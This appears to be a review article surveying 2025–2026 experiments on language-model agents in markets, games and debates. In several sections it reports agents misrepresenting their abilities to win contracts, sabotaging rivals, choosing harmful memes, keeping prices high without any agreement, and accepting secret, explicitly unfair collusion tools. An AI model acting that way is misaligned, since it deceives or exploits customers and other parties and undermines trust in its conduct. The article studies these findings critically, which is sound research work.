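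After 25 rounds, average accuracy over ten runs had risen to 94% in the market that fined errors and fallen to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. In the second market, the agents' output had also fallen to 160 tokens, and the surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Pilgrim and colleagues had turned off the model's separate thinking mode, so it needed to write out its working to get the sums right. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones.

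Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which the program replaced two random agents each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which wasn't statistically significant but may mean that Claude tends to make prompts more thorough when it rewords them. If so, the fines didn't cause all of the improvement in the first market, and the collapse in the second happened even though rewording tended to raise accuracy.

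The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the agents never interacted. Its second market is also extreme, since few customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. But many customers can't easily check the work they buy, and most pay for tokens in some form. A market with both charges would show how large a fine is needed to protect accuracy, but Pilgrim and colleagues leave that to later work.

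In an experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their performance. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Unlike the arithmetic agents, they could see what worked and deliberately change their behaviour.

### Running short of energy

*The Energy Society* tests what agents do when thinking uses up the energy they need to keep running. Its five agents each run on a different open model with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each simulated day, they recommend actions to one another and then choose to attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing. The jobs are exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy. If several agents solve the same one, they split the reward.

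Every token costs energy, and larger models pay more:

C = 0.015 · T · √S

T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model uses 30 units of energy per thousand tokens, and a 9-billion-parameter model uses 45. An agent that runs out of energy stops until another agent donates some.

The researchers ran the simulation in two versions, telling agents to maximise their own energy in the competitive version and the group's total energy in the cooperative one. Competitive agents never donated. They attempted the same job as another agent 12.8 times per run, compared with 8.6 for cooperative agents, partly because cooperative agents spent some turns donating instead of working. When the charge per token was the same for every model, energy was plentiful, and agents attempted the same job about as often in both versions.

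Competition made the agents selfish more than hostile. In a further test, they could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, all in the competitive version. Sabotage may have been rare because the agents were trying to maximise their own energy, and making others poorer didn't increase it. In a contest with only one winner, damaging a rival can be enough to win. Subtler self-interest was more common. For example, competitive agents more often recommended the same job to several others while avoiding it themselves.

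Cooperation mostly changed which agents stayed active and didn't leave the group with more energy. Out of 150 possible agent-days per run, the agents were active for about 112 when cooperating and 109 when competing. The three smallest models gained more energy than they used when competing, but no model did when cooperating. When cooperating, the smaller agents kept donating energy to the two larger ones, which soon ran out again, and some of the donors ran out too.

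### Does harmful behaviour win?

MemeEconomy, the simulated social network described earlier, also included a tournament in which Sakib and colleagues put ten models in the same market and showed each the others' scores. The agents earned points, called karma, by choosing memes and posting them to suitable communities, and earned less when several picked the same community.

Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose harmful memes least often, each in 22–23% of rounds, and took the top three places. Two Gemma models chose harmful memes about 90% of the time and finished last. Qwen3-235B came first but Mistral Small 4 came sixth, so Sakib and colleagues are only half right when they write that these two agents, their "safe-behavior" group, won the tournament.

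The rules made this result likely. If b is a meme's base value, a harmless meme posted in the right community earns 6b. A harmful one has a 30% chance of removal, and each removal costs 4b, so its expected value is

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

Harmful memes had slightly higher base values, but the best harmful meme for each event was still worth only about half as much as the best harmless one. Harmful memes became competitive only when the chance of removal fell below about 9%, so the agents might have finished the tournament in a different order on a platform with weaker moderation.

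More surprisingly, the agents kept choosing harmful memes even though this was a losing option. They didn't know the formula, but their prompt warned that harmful memes could be removed. Having posts removed didn't seem to deter them. They chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a removal, compared with 34.5% after a round without one. Some of this gap arises because the agents that posted the most harmful memes also tended to have more posts removed, so they account for more of the rounds that followed a removal. But based on the tournament's published rates, that alone would produce a gap of only about five percentage points.

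Sakib and colleagues also tested deterrence more directly, outside the tournament. They raised the chance of removal from 30% to 50% and told the models. The share of harmful picks didn't drop, either in ordinary conditions or under survival pressure.

So harmful behaviour can be common even when it doesn't help agents compete. In the market that charged only for tokens, bad answers spread because nobody penalised them, and penalising them would probably have changed which agents survived. But if a model predicts without evidence that provocative content will be popular, a penalty may worsen its results but not change its choices. The penalty then works only if someone eventually replaces the agent.

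### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them £10. A hundred customers a day buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and none will pay more than £20. Prices are in whole pounds.

If both sellers charge £20, each sells 50 units and makes £500 a day. If one cuts its price to £19, it wins all 100 customers and makes £900 that day, while the other makes nothing. The other seller can respond by cutting its own price. Suppose a price war breaks out at once and ends at £11, the competitive level, where each makes £50 a day. Neither can then make more by changing its price while the other stays at £11, because a cut to £10 would leave no profit and an increase would lose every customer.

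Over ten days, a seller makes £5,000 if both keep charging £20. If it undercuts on the first day and the price war follows, it makes £900 that day and £50 on each of the other nine, or £1,350 in total. Sellers that expect each other to retaliate therefore have good reason to keep their prices high, even if they never exchange a message. But if a seller's rival never responded, undercutting would earn £900 every day.

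This also depends on how much the sellers care about the future. Let δ be the value of a pound of profit tomorrow compared with a pound today. Keeping the price high is worth it when

500 / (1 − δ) ≥ 900 + 50δ / (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least about 0.47. Most businesses value tomorrow's profit far more highly than that, so the incentive is strong.

Theory alone can't predict which price two sellers will reach, because many prices between the competitive level and the monopoly level can last in this way. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) therefore began with seven standard learning algorithms that set prices without a language model. They paired the algorithms in markets for identical goods, where the cheaper seller takes every customer. Prices stayed near the maximum when two copies of one algorithm, UCB, competed. But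 prices ended near the competitive level in five of the seven pairings that included UCB and in 20 of the 21 without it, although some pairings took millions of rounds to get there.

### What the sellers can see

Bichler and colleagues then tested language models in two setups. In the first, the model reads the raw record of recent periods, including its rival's prices, and sets one new price each period. In the second, it reads a summary of its own past profits and, every 25 or 50 periods, gives a probability for each possible price. The program draws prices using those probabilities until the next update.

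When two agents with the first set-up competed, prices stayed well above the competitive level, even for identical goods. With the second set-up, prices in the same market fell quickly and stayed near the lowest levels available.

To find out why, Bichler and colleagues changed parts of the first set-up separately, in a market with two slightly different products. Asking for a list of probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. The two changes with the largest effects were hiding the rival's price and replacing the raw record with a summary. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

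The agents' written notes fit this explanation. When agents saw raw records and rival prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war, compared with 3–6% when they saw summaries and rival prices were hidden. In markets with high prices, agents often reasoned that a profitable price cut could lead the rival to lower its prices later, as in the £20 example, and sometimes rejected the cut for that reason. Such notes don't always reflect how a model reached its decision, but here they match the prices the agents set.

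Language models did undercut their rivals when the rivals were slow to adapt. An agent with the second set-up earned 71–72% of the profits over 2,000 periods against four of the standard algorithms. The algorithms were still experimenting with high prices, and the agent kept finding prices just below theirs. An agent with the first set-up faced a simple rule that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every period without one. From the third period on, the agent matched the rule's price exactly instead of undercutting it, so the two shared the customers and the rule kept raising its price. Both prices reached the maximum in period 21 and stayed there.

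Sellers can also coordinate through a shared adviser. Pilgrim and colleagues mention an experiment by Tian in which two sellers coordinated their prices using strategic guidance written by the same model. Hiding rivals' prices may not do much to prevent coordination if the sellers get their strategy from the same source.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and their sellers never made an agreement. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tests whether agents will join an explicit secret alliance. Four agents play a game, and one of them is offered a tool that it can share with a partner of its choice. The tool is either a private message channel or strategic hints that only the two partners see. The offer states that the tool is secret and unfair to the other players.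 The agent can refuse without penalty, and the tool works only if the chosen partner also accepts.

The experiments used two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and make claims about them, and the next player can accuse them of lying. Partners can reveal their cards to each other and choose not to challenge each other's lies. In Cleanup, players collect apples from an orchard that stops producing fruit if nobody cleans the river. They can also freeze their rivals for a few turns, and partners can agree to freeze only players outside the partnership.

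When the offer was openly unfair, ten of the twelve models still accepted both tools, a message channel and hints, at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the offer described the same tools in neutral terms, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the message channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the message channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer but accepted the neutral one.

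These numbers may overstate the models' interest in cheating. The same ten models accepted fair tools, available to every player, at least 95% of the time, so they may accept nearly any tool in a game, especially one like Liar's Bar, where deceiving the other players is part of the rules. Still, an explicit warning that the tool was unfair made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools as well as the unfair ones, so its refusals don't show that it objected to the unfairness.

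The goal in the prompt affected what some models accepted. Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points but kept the game and its scoring. GPT-4.1 then accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, but still always accepted the message channel. DeepSeek-R1 accepted both less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open models that had accepted before still did so nearly every time.

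### Collusion takes a willing partner

Many of these alliances never formed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, but Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of the offers led to a working alliance. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 5%. A single model that refuses can therefore prevent a lot of collusion, as long as the others keep choosing it. An agent that learned from the refusals would presumably look for another partner.

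When alliances did form, they helped their members. Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with four small open models and found that partners coordinated against the other players and created lasting gaps in the scores. They ran each condition with only three random seeds. The strategic hints included an explicit instruction for partners in Liar's Bar not to challenge each other, so the games with hints show what happens when agents follow advice to collude. In games with a message channel, the agents had to work out a plan themselves.

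Keeping prices high also depends on the rival doing the same. Bichler and colleagues matched an agent with the first set-up against an algorithm called coin betting, which used the agent's visible price to work out what each of its own prices would have earned. The algorithm stayed one or two steps below the agent's high price and earned 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the agent stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell to less than a fifth of the maximum. Seeing each other's prices helps sellers keep prices high when both use the information to anticipate retaliation, but a seller that only looks for the most profitable response can use it to undercut its rival.

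Whether agents become rivals or partners also depends on whether they can gain at a third party's expense. Two sellers can both earn more by charging customers more, and two players in a four-player game can both gain at the expense of the other two. But if two agents compete for a single prize they can't share, an alliance offers them nothing because there is nobody else to exploit. None of these experiments varied this factor directly. An experiment could do so by giving the same models the same information and changing only whether a third party could lose from their cooperation.

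## What does rudeness between agents cost?

In the Hunger Game Debate, agents became aggressive because their prompt gave them something to win, so the effect of the aggression is hard to separate from the effect of competing. Mangold instructed one of two debaters to be rude, with nothing to win, and measured how much longer the pair took to agree.

### One rude debater

Each debate was about one of 64 topics, such as whether to ban gambling, make museums free or lower the voting age to 16. A language model wrote a one-sentence persona and a claim for each side. The prompts set both agents' willingness to be persuaded at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On each turn, an agent read the whole discussion and either wrote its next argument or conceded. The moderator model could also end the debate.

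The rude agent's prompt had one extra line, which instructed the agent to be sarcastic in the mild version, to dismiss its opponent's arguments as idiotic in the moderate version, and to insult its opponent and show contempt in the heavy version.

Debates between two polite agents lasted 9.40 arguments on average. Debates with one mildly rude agent lasted 11.30 (20% longer), and those with one moderately rude agent lasted 11.75 (25% longer). Mangold ran about 160 debates in each of these three conditions, and their lengths had a standard deviation of just under three arguments, so differences of about two between the averages are very unlikely to be chance. He left the heavy rudeness condition out of the analysis because the agents refused to write their arguments too often.

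Mangold's explanation is that a rude agent forces the other into defensive loops, in which it restates its arguments, tries to calm things down and clears up misunderstandings. He bases this on reading the transcripts and doesn't report how often it happened. Another possible explanation is that the extra line in the prompt changed not only the agent's tone but probably also its willingness to concede, since an agent that has to call its opponent's arguments idiotic can hardly admit that one of them changed its mind. The experiment didn't include an agent told to disagree hard but politely, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

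The moderator may also have contributed. Its verdicts went into the history that both agents read, so longer debates contained more notes that the agents disagreed.

Mangold treats the delay as a stand-in for money lost at work, as when a rude colleague stretches a 30-minute meeting to 36 minutes. But no people took part, and people in a meeting can change the subject, appeal to a manager or leave. The debate topics also have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether the extra arguments were wasted or led to a better conclusion.

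### Two more models

The agents in that study ran on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Mistral's 24B model, using the same pairs of personas and about 1,000 debates per condition. These two models rarely refused, so the heavy condition produced usable results.

The last column of the table is an estimate of how much text the agents had to read, compared with a polite debate. It doesn't appear in the paper, and the next part explains the calculation.

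| Model | Rudeness of one agent | Arguments per debate | Variance | Estimated reading (polite = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B | None | 9.45 | 7.48 | 1 |
| | Mild | 11.48 | 8.31 | 1.5 |
| | Moderate | 11.82 | 9.02 | 1.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | None | 7.69 | 4.40 | 1 |
| | Mild | 10.91 | 18.31 | 2.3 |
| | Moderate | 12.53 | 42.18 | 3.3 |
| | Heavy | 13.37 | 45.37 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 24B | None | 8.28 | 9.00 | 1 |
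| | Mild | 15.12 | 74.08 | 4.2 |
| | Moderate | 13.12 | 47.85 | 3.0 |
| | Heavy | 20.11 | 259.67 | 9.3 |

The Llama rows come from the first study, although each now includes about 70 more debates than Mangold reported, so only the GPT-OSS and Mistral results are a real replication. Heavy rudeness made debates 74% longer with GPT-OSS and 143% longer with Mistral, both larger effects than with Llama.

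More rudeness didn't always mean a longer debate, since Mistral's debates were shorter at the moderate level than at the mild one. Debate lengths also varied widely under heavy rudeness. The average was 20 arguments, with a variance of 260 (a standard deviation of 16), so some very long debates must have pulled the average up.

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that larger models resist rudeness better, because the effect grew as the models got smaller. But the three models came from three companies and also differ in their training, so the comparison can't show that size is the reason. The study also didn't measure how rude the agents were. Llama refused to play the heavy role, so it may have toned down the moderate one too, which would explain why its debates were shorter. A better test would use several sizes of one model family and have a judge rate the rudeness of the messages.

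### Counting the tokens

The number of arguments understates the cost, because the program sends an agent the whole debate again on every turn. The author of the first argument has no earlier arguments to read, the author of the second has one, and so on. In a debate of T arguments, the agents read a total of

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1) = T(T − 1) / 2

arguments. Doubling the length of a debate therefore roughly quadruples the reading. Long debates count for much more than short ones, so the average depends on the variance σ² as well as the mean μ:

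average reading = (σ² + μ² − μ) / 2

Based on the Llama figures in the table, agents read about 43.7 arguments in a polite debate and 68.5 in a moderately rude one, or 1.57 times as many (1.56 using the figures in Mangold's original paper). For Mistral, heavy rudeness raises the number from 34.6 to 322, which is 9.3 times as many, although the debate is only 2.4 times as long. At 150 tokens per argument, input grows from about 5,200 tokens to 48,300. The added cost of one such debate is small, but it would be noticeable to a company running thousands a day.

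This calculation assumes that all arguments are equally long, that the program never shortens the history, and that the agents read nothing else. But the agents also reread their instructions on every turn, and the amount of text this adds grows only in proportion to the number of turns. If those instructions were as long as three arguments, Mistral's factor would fall from 9.3 to 6.4. The estimate also leaves out the moderator, whose reading grows in much the same way as the agents'. Some providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which would reduce the bill further. The amount of text the agents write should grow only in proportion to the number of arguments, by a factor of 1.25 for Llama and 2.4 for Mistral.

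Rudeness may also change the length of messages and of the replies to them. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) put 570 exam questions to four models, each time with one of seven openings ranging from flattery to threats. Compared with a neutral opening, a rude one shortened ChatGPT-4o's answers by 17% but lengthened those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by 35%. However, the rude opening included the words "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", so a model that answered briefly may just have been following instructions. Nobody seems to have measured how rudeness changes the length of messages between agents.

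### Did the rude agents persuade anyone?

The rude agents' win rate was 60–61% with Llama, 61–64% with GPT-OSS and 74–75% with Mistral, depending on which side of the topic they argued. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold call this a persuasive advantage, but a debate ends when one agent gives in, so an agent that never gives in can't lose, however bad its arguments.

The published figures allow a rough check. Suppose that every win is a concession by the other agent. Polite Llama debates lasted 9.45 arguments, and each agent conceded in half of them on average, which is 5.3 concessions per hundred arguments. With a rude opponent, the polite agent conceded in 61% of debates, but those debates lasted 11.65 arguments on average, so its rate was 5.2 per hundred. The same calculation for all three models gives these concessions per hundred arguments:

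| Model | Each agent when both are polite | Polite agent with a rude opponent | Rude agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 6.0 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The rude agents seem to have won by being hard to convince. If rudeness were persuasive, the polite agents should have conceded faster, but they conceded at about the same rate with Llama and more slowly with the other two models. The rude agents' concession rate fell much further, by about a third with Llama and nearly three quarters with Mistral. This check is crude, because it pools all the levels of rudeness and the paper never defines a win, but the pattern is the same in all three models.

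According to the paper's introduction, toxic agents need significantly fewer rounds to convince their opponent. However, the results show longer debates at every level of rudeness. Both could be true if rude agents won quickly and lost slowly, but the paper doesn't report debate length by winner.

It also claims that extreme rudeness may backfire. With GPT-OSS, the side in favour of the proposition won 54% of the polite debates, 57% with mild rudeness, 45% with moderate and 44% with heavy, and the side against won the rest. But the program chose the rude agent at random from the two sides, so these figures measure how well each side of the topic did and give little evidence of how the rude agent did. Sorting the same debates by which agent was rude could provide that evidence.

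*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) provides more direct evidence on stubbornness. Groups of three agents answered 798 multiple-choice questions over four rounds. Each group had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, and the study used ten such pairings. The stronger agent's influence is the share of questions on which the group chose its answer, counting only those where the two sides gave different answers when working alone and the group ended up with one of those answers.

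When the stronger agent spoke last, its influence was 58.8%. Its influence rose by 9.6 percentage points when a prompt made it less agreeable, and so less accommodating, and fell by 11.1 points when a prompt made it more agreeable. An agent therefore seems to gain influence by refusing to yield, even when the prompt doesn't ask for insults, although a disagreeable agent may also write more bluntly.

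Unlike the incivility studies, this one measured whether the answers were right. Making the stronger agent less agreeable raised the group's accuracy by 1.6 points, while doing the same to the two weaker agents lowered it by 2.4. Stubbornness helped when the stubborn agent was more likely to be right. A developer who picks an agent at random to make rude, as in Mangold's debates, has no reason to expect that benefit.

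### Speaking first

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold also found that the agent that opened the debate had an advantage. It won 68–69% of the time with Llama, 66% with GPT-OSS and 58–62% with Mistral. They offer two explanations. One is that models trained on human approval tend to agree with whatever they have just read, so the second speaker leans towards the first. The other is anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first number or opinion they see, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Other experiments have found anchoring in language models too, for instance when one agent makes the first offer in a price negotiation.

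The study didn't test either explanation. One test would be to write both opening statements in advance and swap their order. As Mangold describes the program, it picks the next speaker at random for each exchange after the opening statements. This should remove a more mundane source of bias, in which both agents become ready to give in at about the same stage and the one whose turn comes first concedes.

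Xu and colleagues found a first-speaker advantage in a different kind of debate. With the same models, questions and number of rounds, moving the stronger agent from last to first raised its influence from 58.8% to 79.8% and the group's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.8%. Speaking order affected which side prevailed somewhat more than whether the group answered correctly.

The advantage of speaking first may not be simple anchoring, in which whatever comes first in the text gets more weight. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents wrote their answers independently and only the order on the page varied. The later answers had more influence. In a live debate, the first speaker also affects what everyone else writes. If the strong agent goes first and the next agent agrees, the third reads two messages in favour of the same answer. This repetition can't explain the advantage in Mangold's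 debates, which had only two agents, so the two results may have different causes.

Setting the terms of a conversation doesn't always bring a better outcome, either. In *CalBench* (2026), agents talk to schedule meetings, and the first speaker often anchors the discussion by proposing times. But the meetings left first speakers 1.84 units worse off than the best possible schedule would have, and later speakers 1.86, a difference well within chance. Agents scheduling a meeting share an interest in agreeing, whereas only one side can win a debate about gambling.

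### When the other side can walk away

Mangold's agents could only keep arguing or give in, but agents in a negotiation can also leave without a deal. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had buyer and seller agents haggle over 350 real products, with an instruction to show anger, fear, happiness or another emotion. They tested five models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both agents in a negotiation used the same model.

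Angry buyers in these conversations negotiated for 6.1 turns on average, compared with 10.6 for neutral buyers, but they reached a deal only 0.39% of the time, compared with 15.3%, and 87% of their negotiations ended in rejection. Length alone is therefore a misleading measure of efficiency here. Deal rates were low overall partly because half of the buyers had a budget below the seller's cost, so no price was acceptable to both sides.

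Neutral buyers give better evidence of how anger affects the other agent, because an angry buyer decides for itself when to leave. They reached a deal with neutral sellers 16.4% of the time and with angry sellers 7.6%. The anger prompt also told sellers to be firm about discounts, which could explain the gap even if tone had no effect. But when Luca and colleagues removed that advice and kept the emotion, the rates were 18.7% and 8.6%, so anger still cut the deal rate by about half. A seller told only to be angry may still become firmer about discounts, however.

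A much larger competition produced similar evidence. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and had the agents negotiate about 120,000 times. Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often. In negotiations over several issues, such as a lease, they also earned more overall. When negotiations ended in a deal, however, warm agents got less from it and dominant agents got more. These findings are correlations, since the people who wrote warm prompts may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they prepared.

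*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a study of people by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which anger won concessions only from counterparts with poor alternatives, which suggests that the chance to leave matters. By the estimate above, a polite agent in Mangold's debates did not give in quickly to a rude opponent, even though it could not leave. The results may differ because language models respond differently from people, or because defending an opinion is different from haggling over a price.

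### Do rude messages make the answers worse?

The incivility studies don't measure the quality of answers, so the closest evidence comes from studies of people being rude to a single model. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) attracted attention by reporting that rudeness helped. On 50 questions, ChatGPT-4o got 84.8% right when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite, a difference of two questions.

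The advantage nearly disappeared when the same researchers repeated the test. In *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a longer paper with the same main title, ChatGPT-4o's accuracy on the 50 questions was 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones. On a larger set of 570 questions, the figures were 81.2% and 81.0%. Tone affected other models more. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell from 82.4% with a neutral prompt to 78.0% with a very rude one and 71.2% with a threat, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with a threat. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored lowest with flattery, so for some models the problem may be any emotional text before the question.

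These effects also depend on the set-up. Kumar and Dobariya used the same 570 questions in their later study of answer length, but reworded the openings and asked the models to show their reasoning. GPT-5-nano then scored 86.9% under threat and 86.4% with a neutral prompt, a gain of half a point where it had previously lost eleven. Either change could be responsible. Reasoning step by step may weaken the effect of rudeness, in which case agents that reason before they reply would be less affected.

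Other groups find small losses from rudeness more often than gains. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), neutral or very polite prompts did better than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons. Few of the differences were statistically significant, and Gemini showed no significant effect on any task. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested prompts in three languages and concluded that the effect of politeness depends on the language, the model and the earlier dialogue. In their study, Llama was the most sensitive to tone and GPT was more robust, but Llama was the least affected in the debates, so sensitivity to tone is probably not a fixed property of a model family.

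None of these experiments is much like a debate in which an agent has to answer insults turn after turn. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) comes a little closer because it uses a whole conversation between an agent and a simulated customer, both running on GPT-4o. Telling the customer to use fewer polite phrases reduced the agent's success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%. But the customer was less polite rather than rude, and the test covered only 18 tasks.

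Records of real conversations can't show whether rudeness causes failure, because failure also makes people rude. *What Characteristics Make ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (2025) found more polite words in conversations that helped software developers than in those that didn't. In one of the unhelpful ones, a developer called ChatGPT a "dimwit" after it got a file name wrong. Long conversations also seem to make people ruder. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that, in conversations of at least twelve user turns, the rate of insults and threats rose from 0.53% at the second turn to 1.25% at the twelfth. So even if rude conversations tend to be longer, the length may have caused the rudeness. Mangold's debates avoid this problem because the program selects which agent will be rude before the debate begins.

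## What makes one agent persuade another, and how does influence spread?

The rude agents in Mangold's debates seem to have won by refusing to give in, but this does not explain what makes an agent give in. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the quality of the argument matters by having language models argue for wrong answers and then replacing parts of their arguments with nonsense. The altered arguments were almost as persuasive as the originals.

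### Counting changed answers

Zhao and colleagues first ask an agent, the persuadee, a question on its own and record its answer, y_B. They then ask the same question again, this time with a message from another agent, the persuader, which argues for a different answer, y_A. The persuadee's new answer is ŷ. Over N questions, three rates describe the outcome:

persuasion rate = (cases where ŷ = y_A) / N

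remain rate = (cases where ŷ = y_B) / N

other rate = 1 − persuasion rate − remain rate

Suppose a persuadee has answered ten questions correctly, each time with A, and the persuader argues for D on all of them. The persuadee then answers D five times, A three times and B once, and once writes something that isn't an option. The persuasion rate is 50%, the remain rate 30% and the other rate 20%. The other rate matters because an agent can abandon a correct answer without adopting the persuader's. If a safeguard cut the persuasion rate to 30% but the agent switched to B instead of D in the other two cases, it would still be wrong on seven of the ten questions.

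A changed answer in this experiment doesn't fully show persuasion. In the prompt that Zhao and colleagues print, the persuadee sees the question, the options and the persuader's message, but not its own earlier answer, so it has no position to defend. It may also change its answer just because it is asked again. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) controls for this with a single-agent baseline, and splits each incoming message into the stated answer and the reasoning to measure their influence separately.

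### Seven models argue for wrong answers

The experiment used seven models: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-7B, Hunyuan-7B and Llama-3-8B. Some are reasoning models, which write out their working in a separate block before they reply. Gemini, Qwen3 and Hunyuan can run with or without this step, so the experiment had ten versions to pair with one another. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and several are small.

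The objective questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Zhao and colleagues kept only those that the persuadee had answered correctly, so every successful persuasion made it give up a correct answer. They instructed the persuader to assume that a wrong answer was true and explain why it made sense. For the subjective questions, they took 1,000 claims from two collections of debatable statements and recorded whether the persuadee supported, opposed or was neutral about each. The persuader then tried to move the persuadee one step, from support or opposition to neutral, or from neutral to either side.

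Agents gave in more often on subjective questions than on exam questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents had no firm knowledge to rely on for the subjective ones. But it was also easier to change an agent's answer on those, since it had to shift its opinion only one step among three options, while on an exam question it had to abandon an answer it knew for one of three wrong ones.

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, the persuadee's ability mattered more than the persuader's. Weaker models gave in more often, but stronger models were not clearly better at persuading. But in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), where models played users who argued with an assistant, the gap between persuaders depended on the assistant's starting position. The strongest model beat the weakest by only 6.3 percentage points when the assistant started out neutral, but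 by 12.4 points when it had an opinion to defend. The persuadees in *Reasoning or Rambling?* couldn't see their earlier answers, which may be one reason the persuader's ability seemed to matter so little.

When the persuader sent its reasoning text along with its argument, the persuasion rate on exam questions rose by about 21 points on average. Turning on the persuader's reasoning without sharing the text lowered the rate by 8.7 points for Gemini and 2.4 for Qwen3, and raised it by 1.7 for Hunyuan. When the same models were being persuaded, reasoning before answering lowered the rate by 3.4 points if the persuader sent only its argument and by 10.4 points if it sent its reasoning too. Asking models without a reasoning mode to think step by step also helped them resist persuasion, but less.

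The evidence that reasoning protects opinions is thinner. As a check on their three categories, Zhao and colleagues had some persuadees rate their agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 and measured how much of the available distance each moved. For a persuader aiming at 5, and a persuadee that moves from E₀ to a higher score E, this is

normalised change = (E − E₀) / (5 − E₀)

so a move from 2 to 4 counts as two thirds. With Qwen2.5-7B as the persuader, Hunyuan moved 0.53 of the way with reasoning and 0.87 without. Zhao and colleagues cite this pair as confirmation. But with the other three persuaders in their table, the figures were 0.86 and 0.90, 0.87 and 0.90, and 0.79 and 0.79, so reasoning made almost no difference.

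### Replacing the reasoning with filler

Shared reasoning may persuade because it is convincing, or just because there is more to read. To find out which, Zhao and colleagues kept the persuader's argument but replaced the accompanying reasoning text. They tested only one pair of models on MMLU, where Hunyuan-7B, with reasoning switched on, tried to persuade Qwen2.5-7B.

| What accompanied the argument | Persuasion rate |
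|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning | 32.4% |

Padding is a meaningless filler token that programs use to make texts equally long. Padding, random tokens and the repeated conclusion each replaced the persuader's reasoning with text of the same length, 362 tokens on average. The reasoning raised the persuasion rate by 19.5 points, and padding raised it by 16.0, about four fifths as much. Repeating the conclusion raised it more than the reasoning did.

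The last row shows that content has some effect on the persuadee. Here the extra text was Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning about the same question, and it made the argument less persuasive than no reasoning at all. Zhao and colleagues conclude that flawed or contradictory reasoning makes an argument less persuasive. Another possible explanation is that Gemini, a much stronger model than Hunyuan, produced reasoning that included the correct answer while working out how to defend a false one, which would have given the persuadee a good reason to reject the argument. Counting how often the correct answer appears in Gemini's texts would help to decide between these explanations. The length of these texts may also have had an effect, because Zhao and colleagues matched only the three kinds of filler to the length of the original.

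### Is it length or repetition?

In a follow-up, Zhao and colleagues set the filler to fixed lengths instead of matching it to the length of the original reasoning. The table shows persuasion rates for four of the six lengths they tried.

| Filler | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0% | 52.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
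| The conclusion, repeated | 62.3% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

The persuasion rate rose with every increase in length, whatever the filler was. The rate was 46.3% for the argument alone. Adding 20 tokens of filler raised it by less than one percentage point, and adding 1,000 raised it by more than 21. Since only the amount of filler changed, it must have caused the increase, at least in this pair of models.

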